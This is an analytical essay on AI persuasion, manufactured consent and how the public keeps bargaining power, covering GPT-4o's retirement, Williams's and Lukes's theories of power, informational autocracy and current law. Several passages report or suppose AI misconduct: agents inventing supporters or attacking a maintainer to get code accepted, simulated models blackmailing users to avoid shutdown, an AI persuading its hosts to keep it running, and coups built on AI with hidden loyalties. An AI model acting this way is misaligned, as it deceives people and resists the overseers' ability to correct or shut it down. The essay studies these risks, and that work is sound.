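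The protests won GPT-4o about six more months. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and did not reverse the decision this time. More than 21,000 people had signed a petition to keep it, according to Small (2026), who also mentions several wrongful-death lawsuits that named the model. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate support for the model, because OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it counted people on free accounts, and the company had restored the model in response to paying customers.

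Consent-based leverage explains the different outcomes fairly well. In August 2025, many paying customers lost access on the same day to a model they valued, and OpenAI could satisfy them immediately by restoring it. By February 2026, OpenAI had made its newer models warmer and more customisable, partly in response to the protests, and most customers had switched to them. The remaining protesters could cost OpenAI much less by leaving, and the lawsuits gave it a reason to remove the model.

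So a system that people like can gain supporters without asking for them. The support was real, and it temporarily changed what OpenAI did. It also affected later models, since OpenAI copied some of what people had liked. If companies keep what attracts loyal users and drop what doesn't, AI systems may become better at winning defenders over time, even if no system plans to.

Users' attachment could make a harmful model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model designed to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee later wrote that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it would die soon. But users also had good reasons to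 object to losing a tool they relied on, and it would be unfair to dismiss all their objections as the product of emotional attachment.

### Could an AI get its way through people?

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes considers how an AI system could get its way by influencing people. It wouldn't need to control factories or weapons if it could persuade the people who do. An agent that persuaded the people who host and power it could keep running even if the public wanted it switched off. Where automation has left only a few administrators, the agent might have to persuade only them.

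Barnes also discusses a reason to doubt this. People evolved among others who could gain by deceiving them, so anyone easy to manipulate would have done badly. We should therefore expect people to be fairly resistant, especially when a lot is at stake.

The evidence partly supports her counterargument. Shambaugh didn't give in, the maintainers in the UK test refused the malicious code, and most of the effect of AI conversations on political opinions faded within months. But people developed their defences against other people, who get tired and have reputations to lose. An agent whose fake identity fails can create another with almost no effort. Those defences may also work better against somebody who is obviously asking for something than against a pleasant assistant that has helped every day for a year.

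How much persuasion an agent needs also depends on its goal. An agent trying to get malicious code accepted has to fool one reviewer for a few minutes, while one trying to avoid being switched off for years would need people to stay loyal even as others gave them reasons not to. Some GPT-4o users were that loyal, but they didn't control the servers the model ran on.

### What developers and regulators watch for

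OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main dangers to test for before releasing a model. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion because of the text the model wrote. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities require extra safeguards. It decided to address the risk through its rules for users, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

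Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a similar policy. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe, large-scale harm.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By signing it, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that it had removed from its own framework three months earlier.

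These thresholds mostly concern manipulation of many people, or of people with great power. An agent that invents a few supporters to fool one software maintainer would probably fall below them. It fits better under rules on loss of control, which the EU code treats as a separate risk. In response to its incident, the UK institute stopped giving agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

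### Finishing a task or building support

Both agents were trying to get one person to accept one piece of code. An agent that sought public backing as a strategy might instead cultivate supporters before it needed anything from them, do so across unrelated tasks, or keep going after its task had ended. MJ Rathbun came closest, because it appealed to the public about how people should treat AI contributors, but it apologised soon afterwards and made no further attacks.

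Anthropic has described simulations in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and others in which agents coached people to disclose confidential information. The blackmail served the model's own survival more directly than anything in the two real incidents. However, it was private pressure on one person in a simulation, which doesn't show that a model could build a popular movement or would try to.

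The two incidents show that agents can deceive or attack people to get approval without an instruction to do so, although there is some doubt about whether MJ Rathbun's operator gave one. They don't show how often this happens. The UK test was run with normal safeguards switched off, and MJ Rathbun became known because its target wrote about it. The institute discovered its incident through an alert about unusual data transfers rather than by looking for persuasion. An agent that sent a town council fifty polite letters under invented names might not have triggered that alert.

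## Does consent count if those who need it produced it?

Suppose a company's chatbot persuades enough residents of a town to win a majority vote for a data centre, and the company gets its permit. The residents could have refused, so they have consented in the sense used here. People usually think that consent also gives the company a right to build and gives those who voted no a reason to accept the result. It is less obvious that consent can do either if the company produced it.

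### Williams's test

In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the English philosopher Bernard Williams argues that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced their acceptance. He calls this the critical theory principle. It builds on a simpler idea, that being able to force people to do something doesn't give anyone the right to. That idea would protect nobody if a ruler could get around it by drilling people into approving of him.

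Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by", and everyone gets most of their beliefs from other people. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he had already suggested sorting these beliefs by asking whether people would give one up if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

His example is a society in which a disadvantaged group believes that the social order is just. Its members think about where this belief came from and notice that they hold it only because people from the more powerful group taught it to them. They then see that these teachers have authority only if the order is just, which is what they teach, and that the teachers benefit from the order, so they might sincerely believe in it and teach it even if it were unjust. The disadvantaged group then has no reason left to believe what it learned.

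On Williams's account, what pupils learn in geography lessons isn't discredited. They may attend only because the law makes them, but their teacher has no obvious motive to lie about the capital of Peru, and they can look it up. A belief is discredited if the power of the person who caused it turns out to be the only thing supporting it, not just because that person has power over us.

The result depends on what else people believe when they apply the test. Almost anything will pass if they keep all their present beliefs, but if they judge by an outsider's standards, the test only measures whether they agree with the outsider. Williams therefore imagines them starting from their own beliefs and gradually questioning them. This is sensible, but it makes the test hard to apply because nobody can be sure where the questioning would end.

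The principle also needs some adjustment to fit AI companies. Williams was mainly thinking of states, which can imprison people, unlike a company with a chatbot. Aytac (2021) criticises the principle in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, arguing that it really rules out circular reasoning, such as trusting a source only because that source vouches for itself. People can reason like this without anyone dominating them. For example, some citizens may accept a state because it rules harshly over another group and belonging to the favoured side has become part of their identity. The state's power has then produced their acceptance without coercing them.

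Aytac counts this against Williams, who wanted to use the principle to detect domination. But it is an advantage when judging AI companies, because if the fault lies in the circular reasoning, the principle can apply to a company that persuades people without threatening anyone.

Failing the test removes only one justification. The data centre might still be good for the town, and the company might have other grounds for building it.

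### People who never want to refuse

Williams's test is about people who ask where their beliefs came from. The sociologist Steven Lukes, in *Power*, is more concerned with people who never ask. He describes three dimensions of power. In the first, which is the easiest to see, residents object to a company's data centre and the company wins the vote anyway. In the second, the company keeps the question off the agenda, so there is no vote. In the third, it shapes what residents want, so they never object. Lukes suggests that this third dimension is the supreme exercise of power, because it prevents the conflict that would have revealed it.

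A contented town looks much the same whether the residents have good reasons to be content or the company has made them so. Lukes therefore refuses to treat a lack of complaints as proof of genuine agreement, since that would rule out manipulated agreement by definition. But it is just as bad to assume that contentment is a symptom of manipulation, because an observer could then ignore anything people say they want. Lukes accepts that claims about people's real interests have to be backed by evidence and open to being proved wrong.

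People can also adjust their wants on their own. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this kind of preference adaptive, because the fox has changed his desires to fit what he can get. It would be strange to justify keeping the grapes from the fox by pointing out that he doesn't want them.

Lukes takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In a survey in India in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Only 2.5% of widows did, although women were worse off in health and nutrition.

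Elster doubts that rulers can produce this sort of resignation on purpose. He thinks some states of mind arise only as by-products, and that trying to produce them directly is self-defeating. Lukes replies that he sees no reason why manipulation couldn't produce them, although anyone who alleges it needs evidence. The experiments on AI persuasion give Lukes some support, since AI systems did change people's opinions when instructed to. But these were opinions about particular policies, and lifelong resignation may be much harder to produce.

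An operator might get residents to adapt their preferences without arguing for its project. If they keep hearing that the data centre will come whatever they do, some will decide they don't mind it. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences are perfectly rational, and that the person's own assessment should help to decide which ones are. For example, a footballer who retires injured and comes to love coaching isn't fooling herself.

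Her old career really was over, though. If the town could have stopped the data centre, the residents adapted to a false claim, and many might change their minds on learning this. If the town couldn't have stopped it, the residents had no chance to refuse, so their acceptance wasn't consent. Either way, the company does little to justify its project by telling people that it is inevitable.

### Agreement by argument alone

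Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom Google DeepMind named its AI mediator, proposed a more demanding standard. He imagined a discussion free of illegitimate power, in which people agree only because of the arguments. If a belief is sound, people could have come to accept it in such a discussion. We can therefore ask what people would have accepted under those conditions, without tracing how they actually came to believe something.

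A resident's conversation with a company's chatbot falls well short of these conditions. The chatbot can write several paragraphs before she finishes a sentence. It will also argue for the same side whatever she writes, even though she may change her mind.

Williams objects that no conversation is free of power, because persuasion is a kind of power even when it works through good arguments. Good teachers, for example, hold their pupils' attention partly by charm. He agrees that some conversations contain no improper power, but doesn't think anyone can define "improper" in general terms before looking at the conversation. This is a good objection to using the ideal to define sound belief, but the ideal is still a useful guide to what to check in a real discussion, such as whether the people affected could speak and get an answer.

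### Is all political opinion manufactured?

If interested parties help to produce every political opinion, the principle might invalidate all consent. Walter Lippmann argued that people know most public affairs only through simplified pictures that they largely get from others. A resident can't survey the groundwater herself, so she has to rely on the company's engineer, the campaigners' engineer or a reporter who spoke to both.

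In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter attacked what he called the classical doctrine of democracy, in which the people have a will of their own and elect representatives to carry it out. He wrote, in a passage quoted on a Beliefnet blog, that the will we find in politics is "largely not a genuine but a manufactured will". In his view, politicians produce it much as advertisers produce demand for soap, and repeating a claim is often more effective than arguing for it. If he is right, the popular will is a result of politics, so politicians can't claim merely to obey it.

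The American political theorist Lisa Disch argues that representation helps to form citizens' preferences rather than just passing them on, and she doesn't see this as a failure of democracy. People whose wells draw on the same groundwater, for example, may not think of themselves as a group until a campaigner claims to speak for them. On this view, a campaigner who stirs up opposition to the data centre in a quiet town is doing the same kind of thing as the company, and what they do is a normal part of democracy. Disch judges representation by whether people can contest the claims that others make on their behalf.

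Williams dismisses the claim that everything is really manipulation. Listening to someone is different from getting hit, and anyone who calls both force still has to explain the difference. But he grants that reasonable people can believe no society could survive if its members fully understood how it worked, and he only hopes they are wrong.

The principle can void some consents without voiding them all, because cases differ in several ways. One is how much of a person's view the interested party produced. Williams's argument is clearest for beliefs that people hold solely because of someone's power. A resident who has read the company's leaflet, talked to her neighbours and seen what the last factory did to the river has drawn her opinion from many sources. If she has heard only from the company's chatbot, her support is much weaker evidence of what she would otherwise have thought.

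Openness matters because people who know someone is trying to persuade them can adjust for it, as Orchinik and Rand's participants partly did when warned.

It also matters whether opponents can reply. A belief that has survived the other side's best reply has been through something like Williams's test in practice. Opponents can reply to a leaflet or a television advert because they can see it, but if a chatbot has thousands of private conversations, they may not know what to answer.

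Finally, it matters who benefits. A company that gains from a data centre will praise it whether or not it is good for the town, so its praise is weak evidence. The company's interest can't be enough to disqualify its arguments, because opponents have interests too, such as the value of their houses, but it is a reason to insist on the other conditions.

An election rally is one-sided and benefits the candidate, but everyone knows whose rally it is, and the other candidate can hold one the next day. Schumpeter and Disch give good reasons to stop looking for a public will that nobody has shaped. Their arguments don't justify a company hiding what it is doing or preventing others from answering.

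### Fake crowds and hidden slants

If a company invents 5,000 supporters for the data centre, there is no consent to assess. Nobody can ask whether these people would still support it if they understood how they had come to do so, because they don't exist. The company has deceived the council, as it would by forging signatures.

Fake supporters may also influence real ones. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that people tend to conform to the views around them. A resident who came round because all her neighbours seemed to have done so has really consented. But if she learned that a computer had written the neighbours' posts, she would have good reason to reconsider, whereas a resident who had wanted the jobs all along would have none.

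A hidden slant is harder to judge, because the supporters are real and the assistant may never tell them anything false. Burtell and Woodside imagine a man who has just watched a political debate. His chatbot companion asks what he thought of it, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one of the candidates, while he thinks they are chatting about his evening.

This fits a definition of manipulation by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, whom Lukes discusses. They say manipulation gets people to comply without recognising where a demand comes from or exactly what it is. The man can't allow for his companion's bias because he doesn't know anyone is trying to influence him. If he later learned that the company behind the chatbot had chosen its candidate, he would have to wonder which of his opinions were worth keeping.

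He could have difficulty finding out whether the chatbot was biased. If he asked it, he would be relying on the source he was trying to check, which is the circular reasoning that Aytac describes. He would need another source, which is easy to find if his friends and newspaper get their information elsewhere, but much harder if they all use the same assistant.

Some slants may be accidents. ChatGPT's answers about the midterms leaned slightly towards users' own parties, and a company trying to win votes for itself would have little reason to design that. Lukes thinks power can shape people's beliefs without anyone intending it to. An accidental slant is a reason to trust an assistant less, but it doesn't manufacture consent in the sense used here, because nobody who needed the consent set out to produce it.

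A small slant can also decide a vote in which almost all the supporters made up their own minds. Suppose 10,100 residents vote for a data centre and 9,900 vote against, and a slanted assistant had persuaded 150 of the supporters to switch from opposing it. More than 98% of the supporters reached their view without the assistant's help, so their consent passes the test, and the company can truthfully say that almost all of them decided for themselves. But without the slant, the project would have lost by 9,950 votes to 10,050.

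### When everything the AI says is true

Now suppose the company is more scrupulous and offers residents a chatbot that makes dozens of claims in favour of the data centre, all true. The experiments suggest this would work well, since AI systems that supplied more information generally changed more minds.

Williams's test gives a mixed result here because accepting a reason is different from taking someone's word for it. If the chatbot says the data centre will pay the town $4 million a year in tax, a resident can check the agreement instead of trusting the company, just as the pupil doesn't have to trust the geography teacher. Each claim can pass the test separately.

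But she also forms an overall judgement, which depends on what the chatbot left out. Suppose there are 40 true points in favour of the project and 40 against, all equally important, and the chatbot gives her 37 of the favourable ones. If she takes these as a fair sample, she will conclude that the case for the project is overwhelming. If she remembers that the chatbot would never mention the other side, she learns only that there are at least 37 points in favour, and she still has to find out the points against.

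Whether the chatbot has manipulated her depends on where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and people disagree about that. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this distinction the chatbot seems to be persuading her, though people can also deceive with true statements. An estate agent who tells a buyer that a house has never flooded, knowing that it is only a month old, misleads him without lying. If the company presents its chatbot as a neutral guide to the project, leaving out the water supply is deceptive in the same way, but if the chatbot is openly the company's advocate, residents know to expect only one side.

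On Bachrach and Baratz's definition, an openly labelled chatbot doesn't manipulate residents, however one-sided it is, because they know who is asking for their support and why. This may be too generous to the chatbot, since influence can bypass people's judgement even when they know exactly where it comes from, as when someone gives in to a persistent salesman.

Defenders of the chatbot can reasonably reply that a long, well-researched book doesn't manipulate its readers. More good reasons ought to be more convincing, and it would be odd if adding true facts made an argument less legitimate. But a person in a short chat has much less opportunity than a book's reader to pause, check sources and read hostile reviews, particularly if long replies arrive almost instantly.

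The disagreement is partly about psychology. If people change their minds because they have weighed the facts, the chatbot has persuaded them in the ordinary way. If they are impressed by the number of facts, or can't think of objections fast enough, it has at least partly bypassed their judgement. The experiments don't show which of these happened.

These experiments come fairly close to running Williams's test. Voters who knew that a chatbot was meant to persuade them still moved towards the candidate it promoted, and Orchinik and Rand's warning weakened the effect without removing it. So some of the effect probably persists when people understand how they are being influenced. This is only a rough guide, because the warning came before the conversation, whereas Williams asks what people would think if they learned the truth afterwards. An average also can't show which individuals would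 have changed their minds back.

On this evidence, consent won by an openly labelled chatbot could count for about as much as most consent in politics, if opponents had a similar chance to reach the same residents before the vote. It would count for much less if the same conversations took place the night before the vote, with no time for anyone to reply. The chatbot's claims would be just as true, but residents would have had no chance to hear the other side and see whether they still agreed.

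Even consent that counts on the day of the vote may not last as long as the data centre, because most of AI's effect on opinions fades within months. This fading doesn't prove that people have recognised the arguments as bad, since they forget good arguments too. But many of the residents the company had won over would no longer agree with it, so it could defend its data centre only by pointing to the earlier vote.

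## What bargaining power would remain, and how could it be protected?

A company may gain no moral right from consent it manufactured, but it still needed people to consent. How much that need limits companies and governments depends on what they lose when people refuse and what they have to spend to prevent refusal, both of which AI could reduce.

### If nobody needs the public's work

Even a sincere refusal has no force if the other side loses nothing by it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people to function. Governments needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Those reasons weaken if AI systems do most of the work and generate most of the tax revenue. Unions lose leverage once an employer can give their members'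 work to AI, and protesters lose it once a government can use AI to predict unrest and stop it before it grows.

Manufactured consent and automation weaken bargaining power in different ways. Suppose a company is negotiating with its staff, with the same numbers as in the earlier example of the town. Faking the staff's agreement would lower r, the chance that their refusal stops the project. Automation would leave r unchanged but raise what the company has left after a walkout. If that rose from 20 to 60 with r at 0.8, the staff's share would fall from 38 to 22, even though nobody had changed their minds or hidden their views.

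Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future with rentier states, whose governments get their money mainly from oil or minerals and so gain little from making their citizens productive. They suggest watching where government revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those of oil, officials would have less financial reason to care whether ordinary people had work.

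Their own examples complicate the argument, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think that policy in such states depends on how seriously the rulers take threats to their power. Oman's rulers were fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s. A ruler who is afraid of his people may therefore spend money on them even if he doesn't need their work.

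Norway is an exception. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes it as a mineral-rich democracy whose oil profits go into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norwegians already had a working democracy when they found oil, so they could claim a share of the profits. This is only one case, but it suggests that people can keep rights they secured before they stopped being needed.

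If the public can keep its bargaining power because rulers fear it, even when they no longer need its work, then automating soldiers and police would matter more than automating offices. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone seizing a country has always needed many people to help, and they describe three ways AI could remove that need. A head of state might command an AI workforce that obeys only him, someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later uses, or a small group might have the only access to the most capable AI. A ruler who took power in one of these ways might need a few engineers instead of the six thousand helpers with something to lose that La Boétie's tyrant needed. Nobody has carried out such a coup, but if one succeeded, even an honest vote against the new ruler might have no effect.

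*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, objects that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough. They think elections could continue while politicians increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law was. A government that no longer needed its citizens would also lose less by taking their rights away.

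A better objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organising. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause serious social conflict before the AI arrives. The November votes against data centres fit his account. But people cast those votes while companies still needed their land and governments still needed their taxes, so the votes are weak evidence of what the same people could do once those needs were gone.

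The dependence argument therefore explains well what people could lose, but it doesn't reliably predict when they would lose it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, wages and other payments for labour still made up around 60% of US GDP, which leaves people some time to turn their leverage into something more durable.

### What rulers pay to look popular

A ruler who spends heavily to win public support presumably expects trouble if he loses it. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent authoritarian leaders, including Vladimir Putin in Russia and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, have kept power more by convincing people that they govern well than by terrorising them.

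They collected data on leaders who lasted at least five years in countries that weren't democracies. Of those who took power in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of those who started in the 1970s to 16% of those who started in the 2000s. (The end of the Cold War and pressure from human rights groups probably explain some of this.)

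In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) present this reasoning as a model. Citizens can't see directly whether their leader is competent, so they judge from their living standards, from propaganda, and from what better-informed people manage to publish in independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can pay for propaganda, censorship, the silence of the well-informed, or police, but this leaves less money for raising the living standards by which citizens judge him.

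Deception also gets harder as the number of well-informed people grows. Guriev and Treisman tested this part of the theory with Gallup polls from more than 120 countries. Where the press was free, people with and without degrees agreed about how free it was. Where the press wasn't free, graduates were up to 8 percentage points less likely than other people to think it was. In authoritarian states, graduates also approved of their leaders less than other people did, but in established democracies they approved more.

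In the 1990s, Peru's secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori and kept receipts and videotapes of the bribes he paid. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out how much it cost to remove each check on the government.

| Whom Montesinos bribed | Cost per month |
| --- | --- |
| Enough politicians for a majority in Congress | Under $300,000 |
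| Judges | About $250,000 (a rough estimate) |
| Television channels | Over $3 million |

Peru's Congress decides by majority, so Montesinos could turn to another member if one asked for too much, and he bribed only 17 of the 69 opposition members. But any one popular television channel could expose him, so he needed all of them, and each owner could demand a large bribe. When one owner turned against him, the government revoked the owner's citizenship so that he could no longer legally own his channel. This led to demonstrations in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned it.

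Montesinos didn't bother to control Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 it repeatedly showed a video of him bribing a congressman. The other channels then broadcast it too, and the government collapsed.

AI makes messages cheap to produce, but Montesinos spent most of his money silencing other people's messages, and producing more messages doesn't help much with that. Silencing would be much easier with fewer independent outlets, so the constraint would weaken if most people got their news through two or three AI assistants. A company that owned one of those assistants could suppress messages there without paying a bribe.

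It also matters who gets the money. A ruler may have to spend a great deal to manufacture consent without the public gaining any bargaining power. In Peru, the $3 million went to channel owners and none of it to their viewers. The public gains only where the ruler has to deliver something people want in order to look competent. Fujimori did deliver some of what Peruvians wanted, since he ended hyperinflation and the economy grew by an average of 4% a year.

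Talgatova (2026), in a review of research on information control, notes that Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin see propaganda and repression as complements that often rise together. If so, a ruler who spends heavily on propaganda isn't necessarily less repressive. An earlier model in Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* found that an incompetent leader's reputation could improve even while living standards fell, as long as economic shocks weren't too large. The need for popularity might then do little to restrain a ruler until a crisis comes.

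Cheaper persuasion doesn't have to favour autocrats everywhere. In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) found that political elites' use of AI for propaganda varied across six countries with weakened democracies, including Hungary, India and Nigeria. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that AI simply strengthens autocracies against open societies.

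The same reasoning applies to an AI company, which can't be overthrown but can lose permits, contracts and customers. Its need for consent will limit it for as long as losing consent hurts it and persuasion stays costly or unreliable.

### When both sides have a persuasive AI

Residents can use AI too, and in theory a rival persuader is a very good defence. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) extended the authors' earlier model to several persuaders and showed that, under certain conditions, adding another never leaves the audience with less information. In the earlier example, the prosecutor won sixty convictions although only thirty defendants were guilty. A defence lawyer with the same powers of investigation would look into those sixty cases and show that thirty of the defendants were innocent.

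This works only if both sides can investigate equally well and the judge hears both. Real residents may hear only one side. Suppose each side's chatbot can move the people it talks to by 12 points, but the company's chatbot talks to 40% of residents and the opponents' chatbot talks to 10%. Average opinion then moves 3.6 points towards the company. The experiments on conspiracy theories showed that a second conversation can undo the first, but this helps only the people who have a second conversation.

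A side without AI would be at a serious disadvantage. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, human persuaders persuaded 24% to 34% of the listeners who had opposed a policy, compared with 48% for AI. AI's lead was smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). All these contests pitted AI against people, so they don't show what happens when two AI systems compete for the same listener.

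If the two sides' persuasion does cancel out, power may pass to whoever supplies the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that winning could come to depend on access to the most powerful systems rather than on having the stronger case. A supplier could charge one side more or give it a weaker model. It could also train the model not to make certain arguments, much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories. That refusal was welcome, but a residents' group fighting an AI company's data centre might not want to depend on that company's chatbot for its arguments. A freely available model with extra training could let the group avoid doing so.

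### Protecting people's judgement

The experiments on conspiracy theories provide good support for a rule that chatbots must argue truthfully, though the rule would do less to limit one-sided arguments made from true claims. Someone would also have to decide what is true, and a government with that power could use it against its critics.

Disclosure is easier to enforce because an inspector doesn't have to judge a chatbot's arguments, only check whether it tells people that it is trying to persuade them. Such a warning roughly halved the persuasive effect in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

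People could also get advice from an AI system that the operator doesn't control. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, modelled how AI might slant such advice. In their model, better-informed people get more informative and less slanted answers, so an adviser may help the least-informed people least. The slant does the most damage when someone's political preferences and existing beliefs conflict, as they might for a resident who usually sides with business but suspects that this data centre would drain her well.

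Egorov and Sonin also describe a test for slant. The tester varies the user's stated goals and beliefs, one at a time, and compares the answers. In the model, this reveals how far the advice responds to the facts, even though the tester can't change them. A consumer group could try the test on real assistants with invented users. Nobody has yet shown that such an adviser protects people from a determined campaign.

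Timing may be the easiest protection. A town can decide what it would require of any data centre before a developer has applied, when no company has much reason to campaign. It can also leave time between a campaign and a vote. AI's effect on opinions fades, so a vote held a month after the last conversation would be much less affected. But a company could keep talking to people until the vote, and in the US a ban on doing so would probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. The drawback of deciding early is that people don't yet know what a developer would offer.

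### Proof that supporters are real people

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to show online that they are human without revealing who they are. Someone first proves to an issuer, such as a government office, that they are a real person who doesn't already have a credential, perhaps by showing a passport in person. The issuer then gives them a digital credential to keep on their phone. When they sign up to a website, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without disclosing which one. The website can limit each person to one account, but it can't learn their name or link the account to their accounts elsewhere.

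The scheme assumes that AI can't pass as a person face to face or break the cryptography. If both assumptions hold, an operator couldn't use software to create 5,000 supporters and would need 5,000 real people. The scheme is an untested design, so there is no evidence yet of how much astroturfing it would prevent.

The risk to privacy depends on the issuer. A badly designed credential could let the issuer and the websites work out together who wrote what. An issuer could also silence people by refusing them credentials. Having several issuers would reduce that power, but if a website accepted credentials from five of them, one person could open five accounts. Some methods of proving uniqueness are themselves intrusive. In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered Worldcoin, a company that scans people's eyes for this purpose, to stop collecting data there.

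Credentials also can't detect real people who publish what an organiser's AI wrote for them. Kunst and colleagues point out that recruiting those people remains costly even though the writing costs almost nothing. A credential would therefore at least make a campaign find a person for every voice, which is easier for a group that has genuine supporters. They locate the abuse mainly in the organiser staying hidden, so a rule that made organisers declare scripted campaigns would address it more directly. (A town would need proof of residence as well, since a credential would work just as well for somebody who lived a thousand miles away.)

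### Opposition that is hard to dismiss

Opponents are harder to dismiss as bots if they do something that is hard to fake. An online petition is a weak signal, because AI can get many more people to sign one. Nobody knows whether AI could get people to do harder things. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in other fields, changes in people's attitudes and changes in their behaviour don't always occur together, so results for petitions may be a poor guide to whether AI could get people to strike.

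Turning up in person takes a genuine opponent an evening. Anyone faking public opinion has to pay people to attend, although this can be cheap. In 2018 The Lens, a news site in New Orleans, revealed that actors had received about $60 each to pose as supporters of a gas power plant at public hearings. A public relations firm had arranged this for the power company Entergy. The city council later fined Entergy $5 million, but the plant went ahead. At $60 each, 5,000 actors would cost $300,000 and one of them would probably reveal the scheme, whereas 5,000 AI-written letters cost almost nothing and have no authors to question.

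Meetings leave out people who work evenings or care for children, so a full hall may not represent the town. A strike is more convincing because the strikers give up wages and the employer loses output. But it works only while the employer needs the strikers, so automation would weaken it both as a signal and as a threat.

A secret ballot is the best available signal of public opinion. Officials check who is entitled to vote and count each person once, so opponents don't have to prove that they are real people. But a ballot can still record opinions that an AI operator has changed, and people can use it only where the law gives them a vote.

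### Polls and assemblies that are hard to capture

Random selection makes it hard for an operator to fill a poll or citizens' assembly with its own supporters. The contrast between Pew's randomly recruited panel and online polls that anyone can join is good evidence for this. But the selection has to be truly random. In 2018, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly removed seven members after learning that a recruiter had found them through people he knew. Many people also decline invitations, so those who take part may differ from those who don't.

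Meeting in person stops AI systems from posing as members, but it doesn't stop whoever runs the meeting from using AI to moderate or summarise it. Open records are the best protection against that. If the organisers publish every contribution, along with the AI's instructions and discarded drafts, opponents can run the same material through another system and see whether objections, such as those about water, disappear. Members may speak less freely if they expect their words to appear online, so the organisers may have to remove names. That makes it harder for outsiders to check that the speakers were real.

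Somebody also has to act on what people find in the records. Abiri proposes that people affected by AI decisions should be able to get an impartial review with published deadlines, and that reviewers should be able to change the rule as well as the individual decision. In a consultation, this would let residents challenge a misleading summary before the council voted. He relies on research that found people more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when they were given reasons they could understand. That is a benefit, but an operator might value review mainly because it makes residents easier to placate.

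### What the law requires now

The European Union has the broadest rules. The United States has a mixture of state laws and older federal ones.

| Rule | What it does | In force since | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour materially, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm; also bans harmful exploitation of age, disability or poverty | 2 February 2025 | Most one-sided but truthful persuasion |
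| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makes chatbots identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious; makes developers mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it; requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | Any duty to say that a chatbot is there to persuade, or for whom |
| California's bot law | Bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election | 1 July 2019 | Fake letters to a council or regulator |
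| US Federal Communications Commission ruling on AI voices | Treats AI voices as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent before phoning a mobile | February 2024 | Chatbots and online posts |
| US Federal Election Commission interpretation | Confirms that an existing ban on candidates fraudulently posing as their rivals also covers AI | September 2024 | Any duty to label AI-made adverts |

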